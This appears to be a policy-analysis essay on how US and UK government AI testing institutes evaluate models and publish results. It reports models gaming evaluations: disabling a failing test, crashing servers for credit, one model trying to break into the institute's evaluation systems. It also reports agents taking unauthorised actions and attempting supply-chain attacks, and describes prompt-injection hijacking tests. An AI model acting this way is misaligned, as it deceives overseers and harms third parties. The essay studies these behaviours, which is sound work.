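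A mixed model can also show why an AI model fails. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging logical arguments, a group of models averaged about 83 percent. NIST reports that their answers to the same question varied more from run to run on the logic task than on the table task. In an extreme case, a model would always solve 83 percent of the table questions and never the rest, but would get each logic question right 83 percent of the time. Taking the majority answer from five tries at each question would then raise the logic score to 96 percent and leave the table score unchanged. The difference matters in security, where attackers can usually repeat an attempt that failed.

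Surprisingly, the question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Testers who sort tasks by how hard people find them should therefore be careful. Digital Today reports that in one UK AISI test, GPT-5.5 took about ten minutes on a task that might take a human expert 12 hours.

### CAISI's own margins of error

CAISI's reports gave more information about uncertainty after AI 800-3 than before it. The table of scores for Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 gave no margins of error. In May 2026 CAISI gave intervals for DeepSeek V4's overall ability but not for its individual benchmark scores, and in July it gave a standard error for nearly every GLM-5.2 score. The timing suggests that the research may have improved the assessments, but the evidence is weak because standard errors are routine in most sciences and CAISI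 didn't cite AI 800-3 in the May or July report.

The July figures also don't seem to come from a mixed model. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 percent of the 285 hacking exercises. The simple formula gives √(0.393 × 0.607/285), or 2.9 points, which matches the margin CAISI published. If the testers ran each exercise once, that is a valid margin for generalized accuracy.

CAISI may have miscalculated the standard errors for its mathematics scores. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a set of 30 problems. That score is impossible in a single run but equals 207 right answers out of 210, so CAISI probably ran the set seven times. The published standard error of 0.8 points matches the simple formula for 210 separate problems. Treating seven answers to one problem as answers to seven different problems would make the margin too wide for benchmark accuracy and usually too narrow for generalized accuracy. If all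 three wrong answers came from the same problem, the standard error for generalized accuracy would be about 1.4 points.

Half a point in olympiad mathematics will not lead anyone to a bad decision, but ExploitBench matters a great deal to officials. CAISI apparently took the same shortcut with that benchmark, where the true standard error could be up to seven times the published one. CAISI also did not state which kind of accuracy it was estimating, although its own researchers had urged evaluators to do so five months earlier.

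### Guides for other testers

NIST also writes guides for people who test models elsewhere. On 30 January 2026 it published a draft of AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmarks. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It also notes that such tests are especially useful to evaluators with "constraints on time, expertise, or resources". CAISI drew on its experience of testing models with American companies to write the guide, which makes it a good example of how testing models can help a public body advise other testers.

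CAISI asked for comments by 31 March but did not plan to publish them, so outsiders can see only the objections that reviewers released themselves. One of these, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), presents findings by the university's researchers on the reliability of AI agents. By late November, NIST's list of the centre's news showed no final version of AI 800-2, but it did include AI 800-4, which draws on workshops and a literature review to describe current practices and difficulties after a system is deployed.

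The newest draft, SP 2400-801, is about uplift, or how much better people do a task with AI than without it. NIST published it on 24 November as *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The "SI" in the title follows the government's new vocabulary.

Uplift is closer to what a minister wants to know than a benchmark score is, but it is slow and expensive to measure. Suppose 30 percent of beginners can complete a task with a web search and 45 percent can with a model. Testers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Recruiting and supervising 320 people takes far longer than running a benchmark, and the model may have a successor before they finish. Testers clearly need a guide, but comments are open until 22 February 2027, so no assessment can follow the final version before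 that spring.

NIST is also trying to deal with contamination through a programme, launched in July 2026, that keeps test data hidden from developers. Researchers can contribute their own datasets, and NIST runs the leading models on them and sends back the comparison (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Developers can also submit models. If the programme works, outsiders will help write secret tasks, which CAISI has so far done largely by itself.

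### Inspect and the simulated networks

UK AISI's most widely used contribution is probably Inspect, a free software framework for testing language models that it released in April 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, the tools a model may use and a way of scoring the answers. Inspect runs the model and records everything in a log. The model often works in a loop where it reasons, issues a command, reads the result and tries again. UK AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests and a toolkit for isolating a model from other computers while it runs.

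CAISI depends on this British software. It used Inspect's built-in agent to test DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect and ran the existing Inspect version of FrontierScience, a science benchmark. Using Inspect makes the methods easier to repeat, since another team can download the same agent and set the same token limits.

But shared software makes the two institutes' results less independent. If Inspect's agent mishandled a new model's reasoning, as the Japanese testers' setup did with GLM-5.3, the British and American scores could both be too low, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

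UK AISI's two simulated networks, or cyber ranges, moved fastest from research to use in assessments. "The Last Ones" is modelled on a company's network and "Cooling Tower" on industrial control systems. Both test whether a model can carry out many steps in sequence, which a short hacking task can't show.

UK AISI announced its study of seven models on the two ranges early in 2026. By the end of July it had used at least one of the ranges to assess Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which the short tasks don't measure. In the GPT-5.5 assessment, according to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time on the hardest short tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, so the two models looked about equal. GPT-5.5 then completed the range "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts.

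A range takes months to build, but testers can then run a new model on it in days. The earlier work of building "The Last Ones" made the rapid test of Kimi K3 much better, because without that range the testers would have had only ExploitBench results to report.

UK AISI has also used its research on token limits in its own assessments. The institute and the security firm Irregular found that recent models solve more hacking tasks when testers let them use more tokens. A later study found that raising the limit also changes how fast the best models seem to be improving. In July, UK AISI therefore repeated its comparison of open and closed models at 20 times the usual token limit.

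CAISI kept a fixed limit of 1 million tokens per hacking exercise, using a weighted count that gives most input tokens little weight. This limit and CAISI's simple agent software suit comparisons between models, but they may hide what a patient attacker could do. CAISI suspects its limits are one reason its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a software benchmark, tend to be lower than other testers'.

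### Statistics for small and unreliable data

Long tests are expensive, so testers can run only a few attempts, a problem that some of UK AISI's research addresses. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes analysing such tests with hierarchical Bayesian models. These models group attempts by task and tasks into broader groups, and use the results from similar tasks when estimating performance on each one.

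In a simplified, invented example, models usually solve 30 percent of the tasks in some group, and the testers give that average the weight of four attempts. If a model solves a new task on its only attempt, the raw success rate is 100 percent, but the estimate is (1 + 4 × 0.3)/(1 + 4), or 44 percent. If it succeeds on nine of ten attempts, the estimate rises to 73 percent. This keeps testers from overrating one lucky run. The drawback for a security institute is that a model with a real and unexpected ability will look ordinary until it has shown that ability several times.

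The *HiBayES* software reads Inspect's logs, so using it should require little extra work. It suits sparse data, such as the ten attempts on one simulated network in UK AISI and CAISI's Kimi K3 assessment. The assessment does not mention HiBayES, however, and gives no margin of error for the average number of steps.

A second paper, from July 2025, examines automated graders, the language models that score other models' answers. UK AISI notes that these graders tend to favour models from their own family and may also prefer long answers. The paper's method estimates these biases together with the tested models' performance. In a simple version, the grade depends on how good the tested model is, how strict the grader is, and an extra term for cases where both come from the same family. If the extra term is clearly above zero, the grader favours related models, and testers can correct for it.

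In July, CAISI used automated graders to score FrontierScience answers and to decide whether GLM-5.2 had complied with dangerous requests. It did not report how often the graders agreed with people. A comparison of American and Chinese models ought to include that check, because a grader from an American model family could score related models too highly.

In 2026 the institute also released optstop, a tool that decides when to stop running a test. To get a margin of error of 10 percentage points, testers need about 96 attempts at a task the model solves half the time, but only about 35 at one it solves a tenth of the time. Giving both tasks the same number of attempts wastes money on one of them. optstop continues testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. This could ease the conflict between speed and precision a little, provided testers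 choose the stopping rule beforehand. Otherwise they might stop as soon as the result looks interesting.

### Models that cheat

Analysis of transcripts, the logs of everything a model did, is the clearest example of a method that grew out of a problem in real tests. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* described how CAISI had built a tool that uses a language model to search CAISI's old transcripts for cheating.

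The counts in NIST's full write-up vary widely between benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models repair real software, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the automatic checks without properly fixing the fault. In one case, it switched off the failing check. The five tasks are about 1 percent of the total, so the effect on the score is small.

CVE-Bench fared worse. Its tasks require models to attack a server through a particular known flaw, but in at least three of the 15, several models got credit another way. GPT-4o, for example, sent endless random data to a server until the server stopped responding. This doesn't require understanding the flaw, so models could pass at least a fifth of the tasks without the intended skill. More runs would have made the scores more precise without fixing this problem.

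According to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI then contributed lessons from this search to a joint paper with UK AISI and advised on the features of Inspect Scout, UK AISI's new tool for reading logs. The joint paper, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), also has authors from Princeton, RAND and the evaluation group METR.

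In their running example, by contrast, a test understated what models could do. They gave models ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench hacking tasks, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the logs, they found that models had stopped halfway or declined a step as "too dangerous". They searched all the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed many refusals because different models refuse in different words, so they concluded that they needed a language model to sort the logs. Without reading the logs, they would have attributed the low scores to a lack of skill, when the cause was partly an unwillingness that an attacker may be able to overcome.

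Dubois and colleagues note that it is tempting to rush or skip the manual reading. The temptation will be strongest for testers with a deadline. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) states that staff manually review transcripts for all of the institute's published capability evaluations. To the institute's knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected a published result.

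The same article shows why the review is necessary. All five models in the analysis tried to cheat in hacking tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. UK AISI regards its figures as minimums because its automated monitor misses some cases. Asking the models about their cheating helped little, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. In one badly configured test that had no solution, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

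CAISI's record on reporting transcript reviews is weaker. In its 2025 write-up, NIST encouraged evaluators to use transcript review tools and to describe their review methods when they report results. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 both include tests where models use tools, but neither mentions transcript review. The joint Kimi K3 assessment, which came out two days after UK AISI's promise, doesn't mention it either. The testers may well have reviewed the transcripts, but readers can't tell without a sentence saying so.

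UK AISI warns that the checking slows down its results and that faster releases may leave evaluators too little time for it. One response is to make reading the logs faster. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that divides a long log into phases, labels each one and links every label to the place in the log that supports it.

They tried it on a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent started 79 sub-agents, which generated 89 percent of the run's roughly 13 million tokens. The labels showed a lot of operational work and writing, and little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses. Someone who read only the finished paper might not have noticed this.

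Pilditch and colleagues present it only as a demonstration on a single run. They allow testers to use several language models as judges, but warn that the judges can agree on a wrong label. The tool saves reading time, but a human expert still has to check a sample of the labels.

Live tests have also led UK AISI to study more alarming behaviour. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened its security and examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. In September it reported a new simulation in which GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The incident probably prompted this simulation, although the institute's list of posts doesn't give the reason for it. A laboratory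 that studied only old benchmarks would probably not have thought of running one.

Outside researchers were using or discussing the transcript methods within months of publication. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) follows the seven steps and uses Inspect Scout to look for answers that don't match a model's reasoning. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites Inspect, CAISI's cheating study and the joint paper. More public information is available about how some academics applied the methods than about how CAISI did.

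### Counting papers and assessments

If urgent requests were crowding out research, a testing body might publish fewer papers on methods in years when it published more assessments. The table gives a rough count of both from UK AISI's list of posts. Assessments are posts that mainly judge particular models, and method posts are those that mainly present software, benchmarks, statistics or findings about how to test. The table leaves out posts about partnerships, grants and policy.

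| Year | Assessments | Method posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, from February | 3 | 5 |
| 2025 | 1 | 10 |
| 2026, to 26 October | 5 | 14 |

Both numbers were higher in 2026 than in 2025, so there is no sign of displacement. A different reader might put two or three posts in the other column, but the conclusion would be the same.

The count is poor evidence about workload, though. UK AISI tests many models without publishing a post about them, so the single assessment in 2025 greatly understates its work for officials and companies. A short post and a year-long study each count once. Research also appears months after the work is done, so the effect of a busy summer might not appear in the count until the following year. The institute may also have grown, so both columns could rise even if urgent work took up a larger share of staff time. Records of staff hours would settle the question, but neither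 institute publishes them.

UK AISI seems to have a fairly stable group that specialises in methods, which may be one reason the research has continued. Luettgau, Coppock, Dubois and Cozmin Ududec wrote *HiBayES* with a colleague in 2025, all four worked on the seven-step paper in 2026, and Ududec also worked on *Transect*. Having such a group protects the research from urgent requests, but if other people write the assessments, it may also explain why some of the group's statistical methods have not visibly reached them.

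CAISI's calendar looks more like a case of model testing displacing work on methods. The centre released the draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026, AI 800-3 in February and AI 800-4 soon after. It then produced four assessments of Chinese models between May and September, and privately tested Fable and GPT-5.6. NIST's list of the centre's news shows no further document on testing methods until the uplift draft in late November, though CAISI staff contributed to the joint paper on transcripts in April.

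This pattern also has an innocent explanation, because a guide takes months to write and somebody must have been working on the uplift draft over the summer. The unfinished work is better evidence. AI 800-2 has apparently remained a draft since its comment period closed in March, and the promised descriptions of PortBench and the IRT method are still missing. Readers need those descriptions to check the eight-month figure fully.

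## Who decides what is published

Brand and Lambert could trace most of DeepSeek V4's eight-month lag to three benchmarks only because CAISI had published the scores on all nine. Readers can also spot CAISI's probable mistake with its ExploitBench standard errors because one public report gives the score, the number of tasks and the margin of error. Finding such problems doesn't require access to the models or to secret information.

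Nobody outside government can check CAISI's June tests of Fable 5 in this way. The only public evidence that CAISI thought the model's safeguards "extraordinarily strong" is Anthropic's word. If the testers tried too few attacks, no outsider will find out, though colleagues in other agencies might. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from May 2026, describes a task force of experts from across government who regularly comment on CAISI's evaluations. Their comments are a useful check, but they fall short of outside review because the experts work for the same government as the testers.

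### Who can hold back a result

Testers need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, so the developer can set conditions. The American institute's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, were memoranda of understanding, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Under the agreements that CAISI announced in May 2026, companies often hand over models with weakened safeguards or none, and some testing can take place in classified settings. NIST's announcement doesn't mention who may publish the results, but a company that hands over a model with weakened or no safeguards will probably want a say in what is published.

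A developer can also refuse a tester access to its next model, whatever the agreement allows. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI first, although similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic gave no explanation, and British officials suspected that American companies were becoming protectionist. UK AISI had recently published a post about unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5, but there is no evidence that this was the reason. Still, a tester that publishes criticism of a developer now has some reason to worry about losing access to the next model.

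The developer of an open-weight model has no such hold over testers, and a company whose model is on public sale has less of one. The Associated Press story published by ABC News compares AI testing with car crash tests, whose results the US road safety agency shares with the public. That agency buys its cars from dealers, so a carmaker can't withhold one. Similarly, for its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the safeguards of American models in the configuration the public gets. Such tests depend much less on a developer's goodwill than tests of an unreleased model do.

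The parent department can hold results back too. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Narayan added that the institute aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Without a list of the models tested, outsiders can't tell which results are missing.

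Security agencies have the most power over what is published, because they can classify a result and make disclosing it a crime. They gained a much larger role in American AI testing in June 2026.

### The American halt

The dispute over CAISI's publications began with a web page on which the Commerce Department announced CAISI's latest testing agreements on 5 May 2026. The announcement had disappeared by the following Monday, and its link later led to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). CAISI's site had general information but none of the specifics about pre-release testing, according to TNW's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Neither the department nor the White House gave Reuters a reason. Nothing suggests that the agreements themselves ended.

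On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It makes the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responsible for building a classified process to measure how well AI models can hack and decide which of them count as "covered frontier models". The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, but Commerce, which houses the government's specialist AI testers, does not share in the final decision.

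The order directs the three agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but doesn't mention sharing them with the public. It is also unclear who decides what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, read the order as leaving this to the NSA's director. But the order seems to let the director decide which models are "covered", not what is shared, so the three agencies may have to decide that together. The order also allows nondisclosure requirements when a developer hands over a model.

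The arrangement is voluntary, and the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that a developer could apparently release a model over the government's objections once the 30-day review ends. If the assessment is classified, the model's customers might never learn of the objections.

Still, the classified process covers only hacking ability, so it gives no reason to withhold a test of a model's chemistry or mathematics. The order also does not tell CAISI to stop publishing. On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had separately told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI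 would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The story relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders had no text to consult. They couldn't tell whether the pause covered Chinese models or guides to testing, or what would end it.

On 26 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. The letter argued that open findings help later researchers, and asked only that the White House let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). Four days later, the senator's press release had a firmer headline, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). All the published findings that Budd specifically praised concerned Chinese models, so the administration could meet much of his complaint without publishing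 anything about American ones.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and removed the page on the agreements, and wanted an answer by 1 September. But most of the letter is about the lack of results on Communist Party talking points and censorship in CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models. The president's AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish such results "as appropriate". The public reports don't show whether CAISI dropped the test or ran it without publishing the results.

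### What NIST published after June

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". This is wrong as a general statement, because the centre published the following, among other work, after the reported halt.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese open-weight model |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Chinese model, with open weights planned |
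| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese open-weight model |
| Autumn | Key practices for incident readiness and response | Guidance on incidents in training and testing |
| 24 November | Draft guide to measuring uplift | Testing methods |

The AP's claim is much closer to the truth for American models. CAISI tested Anthropic's new model and GPT-5.6 in June, but NIST's list of the centre's news contains no assessment of either. The list is incomplete (it lacks the December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking), so it could be missing a report on these models too. But the journalists and members of Congress who were asking about the halt would probably have mentioned a public report on either model, and none of them did.

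The halt may have changed little. The last assessments on record with an American model as their main subject are the joint US-UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, from late 2024, so CAISI had apparently gone about 18 months without publishing one before the halt. The halt may have blocked reports in preparation, but it didn't interrupt a regular series.

Within six weeks, CAISI (2026) published another report on a Chinese model, its assessment of GLM-5.2. The pause may never have applied to Chinese models, since reporting on them is one of CAISI's tasks under the Action Plan, or officials may have quietly lifted it in July.

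The US government has published some figures on the hacking ability of American models. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI gave hacking scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, measured with their outer safeguards switched off. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI didn't name the leading American models in the text of their Kimi K3 assessment, so readers can't tell from it which of them did best on the simulated network.

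Some accounts also exaggerate how much CAISI published before June. In the May announcement, NIST wrote that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) described these as published evaluations that served as "a shared public baseline". CAISI had published closer to five: the two joint tests from 2024, the DeepSeek comparison of 2025, and the evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4. NIST may have counted several tests of one model separately, so the totals aren't strictly comparable. But most of CAISI's results were not public even before the halt.

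### Reporting only on rivals

Suppose a testing body examines ten American and ten Chinese models and finds a serious weakness in three of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers will see three weak Chinese models and no weak American ones, which is a false picture even if every report is accurate. Medical researchers call this publication bias, and testers can't reduce it by adding tasks or narrowing the margins of error in the reports they publish.

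CAISI's practice is less extreme than this, because its reports on Chinese models include American ones for comparison. GLM-5.2 even scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on two of the three mathematics tests. But CAISI chooses the American models to show how the Chinese model compares, so it has little reason to look for faults specific to them. For the safeguards tests in the GLM-5.2 report, it used GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus, but not Fable 5, whose safeguards had led to export controls in June.

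CAISI has told the public how GLM-5.2 responded to 30 malicious requests, but not how Fable responded to any. There is an innocent explanation, since Fable was offline for about two of the three weeks between GLM-5.2's release and the end of the assessment.

An official who relies on the public reports could therefore misjudge which models are most dangerous. According to CAISI's July figures, the best American models were much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. Their developers can add safeguards, but these lower the risk only if they work, and the tests that would show whether they work are unpublished.

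Mistakes are also more likely to go uncorrected in private results. Anyone can criticise a published report on DeepSeek, and several people have. Outside government, few people other than the developer can criticise a private report on an American model. The developer will complain if the result is too harsh but has little reason to point out that it is too favourable.

The imbalance may be due more to which models are open-weight than to politics. Testers don't need an agreement to evaluate open-weight models, and the best of those are Chinese, so even a neutral body would probably publish more about Chinese models. A better test of CAISI's neutrality would be how it treats American open-weight models. NIST lists no assessment devoted to one, but perhaps none was strong enough to be worth assessing.

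### British findings and who words them

The public learns more about government tests of American models from UK AISI than from CAISI. Some of this information comes from the developers' own system cards, where Transformer found UK AISI's discoveries listed.

But the company writes the system card, so it decides which findings to include, how serious to make them sound, and whether to say how many attempts they took. It also has more reason to mention a weakness it has fixed than one it hasn't. A system card is therefore good evidence that UK AISI found something, but weak evidence of how much it found.

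Sometimes the institute leaves the companies to report the results. UK AISI once announced that it and CAISI had been helping Anthropic and OpenAI find and fix weaknesses in their systems, and referred readers to the two companies' websites for the details. It credited the companies with providing the deep access the work required, including non-public tools and details of safeguards. This access probably made the tests better, because testers who know how a filter works can target its weak points and are less likely to declare it sound by mistake. But the companies under test wrote the main public account of the results.

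UK AISI controls the wording of the reports it publishes itself, and it includes findings that reflect badly on American companies, such as the supply-chain attacks that Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra attempted in its tests. But developers see the results before the government does, at least under the institute's early practice, so they have a chance to correct errors and perhaps argue about wording.

The institute also publishes findings without naming the models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain malicious requests. The institute also found weaknesses in every system it tested. These findings can help a minister judge whether safeguards are improving. But without the models' names, a hospital can't use them to choose between suppliers, and other laboratories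 can't repeat the comparison. The report serves transparency and public trust only up to a point, though the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives both as reasons for publishing it.

The British arrangement depends more on habit and goodwill than on rules. In its founding paper, the UK government promised "publicly accountable evaluations", but this conflicts with the need for secrecy when a sensitive test produces an important result. Members of Parliament could resolve some of the conflict by hearing evidence in private meetings. However, on 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its request to meet in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

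### Reasons for secrecy

A testing body has good reason to withhold some material. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, and test questions lose their value once they leak into training data. But neither reason justifies withholding the number of attempts, the success rate or the margin of error, which are of little use to an attacker and are what a critic needs most.

There is also an argument for keeping secret the threshold at which a model becomes "covered" under the June order. A company that knew the exact score could train a model to fall just short of it. Secrecy would make this harder, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the standard. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, observed that the order leaves open how the government will decide which models qualify.

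Budd accepted that foreign theft of American technology is a real risk. A spy might use a public ranking of models by hacking ability to choose which one to steal. But developers announce such abilities themselves, which weakens this argument.

The best reason for secrecy is probably that it helps keep developers' trust. Because access is voluntary, a company that expects a damaging headline may provide a more restricted version of its model, or nothing at all, and testers would then underestimate what the model can do. A promise of confidentiality can therefore make the tests more valid, but it also prevents outside review. Validity and outside review are two of the six properties of a rigorous test, and more time would not resolve the conflict between them.

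### Between publishing and withholding

CAISI already publishes the methods, but not the tasks, for some of its private tests. One such test in the GLM-5.2 report measures agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails, calendar entries or documents that an AI agent reads. For each model and situation, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on one set of cases, chose the most successful, and measured its success rate on a separate set so that a lucky attack would not inflate the result. Readers can check this precaution without seeing the test cases.

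The report also discloses that CAISI scored answers to its private set of biology questions on whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not on whether the answer was correct. A model that confidently invented a laboratory procedure would look dangerous on this test. Without this disclosure, readers might take a high score as proof that the model can help somebody make a weapon.

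Descriptions of methods can't reveal a badly written question or a fault in the software. The Japanese testers' faulty first setup for GLM-5.3 would probably have looked reasonable in a written description. In June 2026 UK AISI released parts of the research software behind its evaluations, so other testers can inspect them for such faults.

Delayed release suits closed models better than open-weight models, which a company can't fix after release. Security researchers commonly report a software flaw to the company in private and publish it after the company has had time to fix it. UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre see promise in similar programmes for AI safeguards, in which companies reward outsiders who report ways around them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also warned that sorting through the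 reports can take a lot of work. A testing body could likewise hold back its own findings until the company has fixed the flaw, or for a set number of months if no fix comes.

A delay in publication would hurt officials outside the testing body more than it would hurt researchers. A Fable 5 report published this December could not have helped anyone decide about export controls in June. But it could still show whether CAISI tried enough different attacks, and other testers could learn from it before they examine the next model.

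If even a delayed report is too risky, outsiders with security clearance could read the full results. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends standard levels of access for outside evaluators. These range from black-box access, where the evaluator sees only a model's answers, to white-box access, where the evaluator can also examine the model's inner workings. Evaluators would get only the access they need, for a limited time.

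RUSI discusses access to models, but a government could handle access to test results the same way. A cleared reviewer might read the whole file and publish one page on whether the testers fixed their choices in advance and ran enough attempts to support their conclusion. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed as assessors could do this. The public would still have to trust reviewers whose work it can't see, so it would matter a lot who appointed them. If the White House offices that already direct much of CAISI's work also chose its reviewers, the review would add little.

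Publication bias needs a different remedy, because readers of even the most careful report can't tell which other reports are missing. Medical journals deal with this by requiring researchers to register a clinical trial before it starts. A testing body could likewise keep a public list of the evaluations it has begun, and add each model's name once the model is on the market. The list would contain no jailbreaks or test questions, and little that a developer would need to hide after release. The British government currently declines to reveal even this information, and the Commerce Department took down the announcement that gave NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations.

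## Staff, money and turnover

CAISI is small, and the people who could finish its guide to benchmarks and write the missing description of PortBench are probably also the people who test new models. These gaps may therefore be due to a lack of staff time rather than secrecy. A testing body's ability to protect research from urgent requests depends partly on how many staff it has, how long they stay and who can reassign them.

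### Money and headcount

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, so Transformer estimates its 2026 funding at about $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. Transformer, counting half the loan, puts that at almost six times CAISI's funding. The Associated Press story on ABC News leaves out the loan and puts it at about eight times.

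The lower American figure is the better guide for research that takes years. A loan can pay for computing or a short contract, but it is a poor basis for permanent hires because it runs out after two years and CAISI presumably has to repay it.

UK AISI grew quickly. In 2023 the government told Parliament that the Frontier AI Taskforce had 14 researchers (Parallel Parliament). The institute had more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy, operations and strategy teams, by the time of the 2025–26 annual report by DSIT (2026), the science department that then housed it. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so CAISI probably has a few dozen people.

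UK AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, so it has somewhat less than twice as much to spend per person. It gives out some of this money as research grants and can spend some on longer tests. UK AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

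Staff often cost more than computing when the model is cheap to run. If six people on £105,000 a year spend three weeks on a test, their pay is about £36,000, many times the estimated cost of a hundred attempts at "The Last Ones" with GLM-5.2. An expensive closed model could cost many times more to run, but a bigger computing budget doesn't provide the staff needed to read the logs.

### Pay and length of stay

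The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security researcher* advertisement lists five pay levels. At each level, about half the total is a "technical talent allowance" on top of a base salary.

| Level | Total pay | Base salary within it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 |

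The allowance lets UK AISI outbid much of the public research sector for staff. In 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, offered £45,505 to £51,241 for a fixed-term job on cyber resilience. A Level 4 researcher at UK AISI would earn less than that on base salary alone, but gets at least £85,000 with the allowance. AI developers are harder to compete with because they can offer shares as well as a salary.

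The AI Security Institute's job advertisement and website differ on how its employer pension contribution is calculated. The *Research Scientist, AISI* advertisement lists a contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, or 28.97 percent of the full salary. According to the institute's *Careers* page, the same percentage applies only to base salary, which would make the contribution £12,311. New entrants normally start at the bottom of their pay band, so recruiters have little room to improve an offer.

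According to the cyber advertisement, candidates should stay for at least 24 months. If everyone left at that point, a team of 20 would replace ten people a year. Many will stay longer, so this is close to a worst case. But a guide can take more than a year to go from draft to final version, so someone who starts one halfway through a two-year stay may leave before finishing it.

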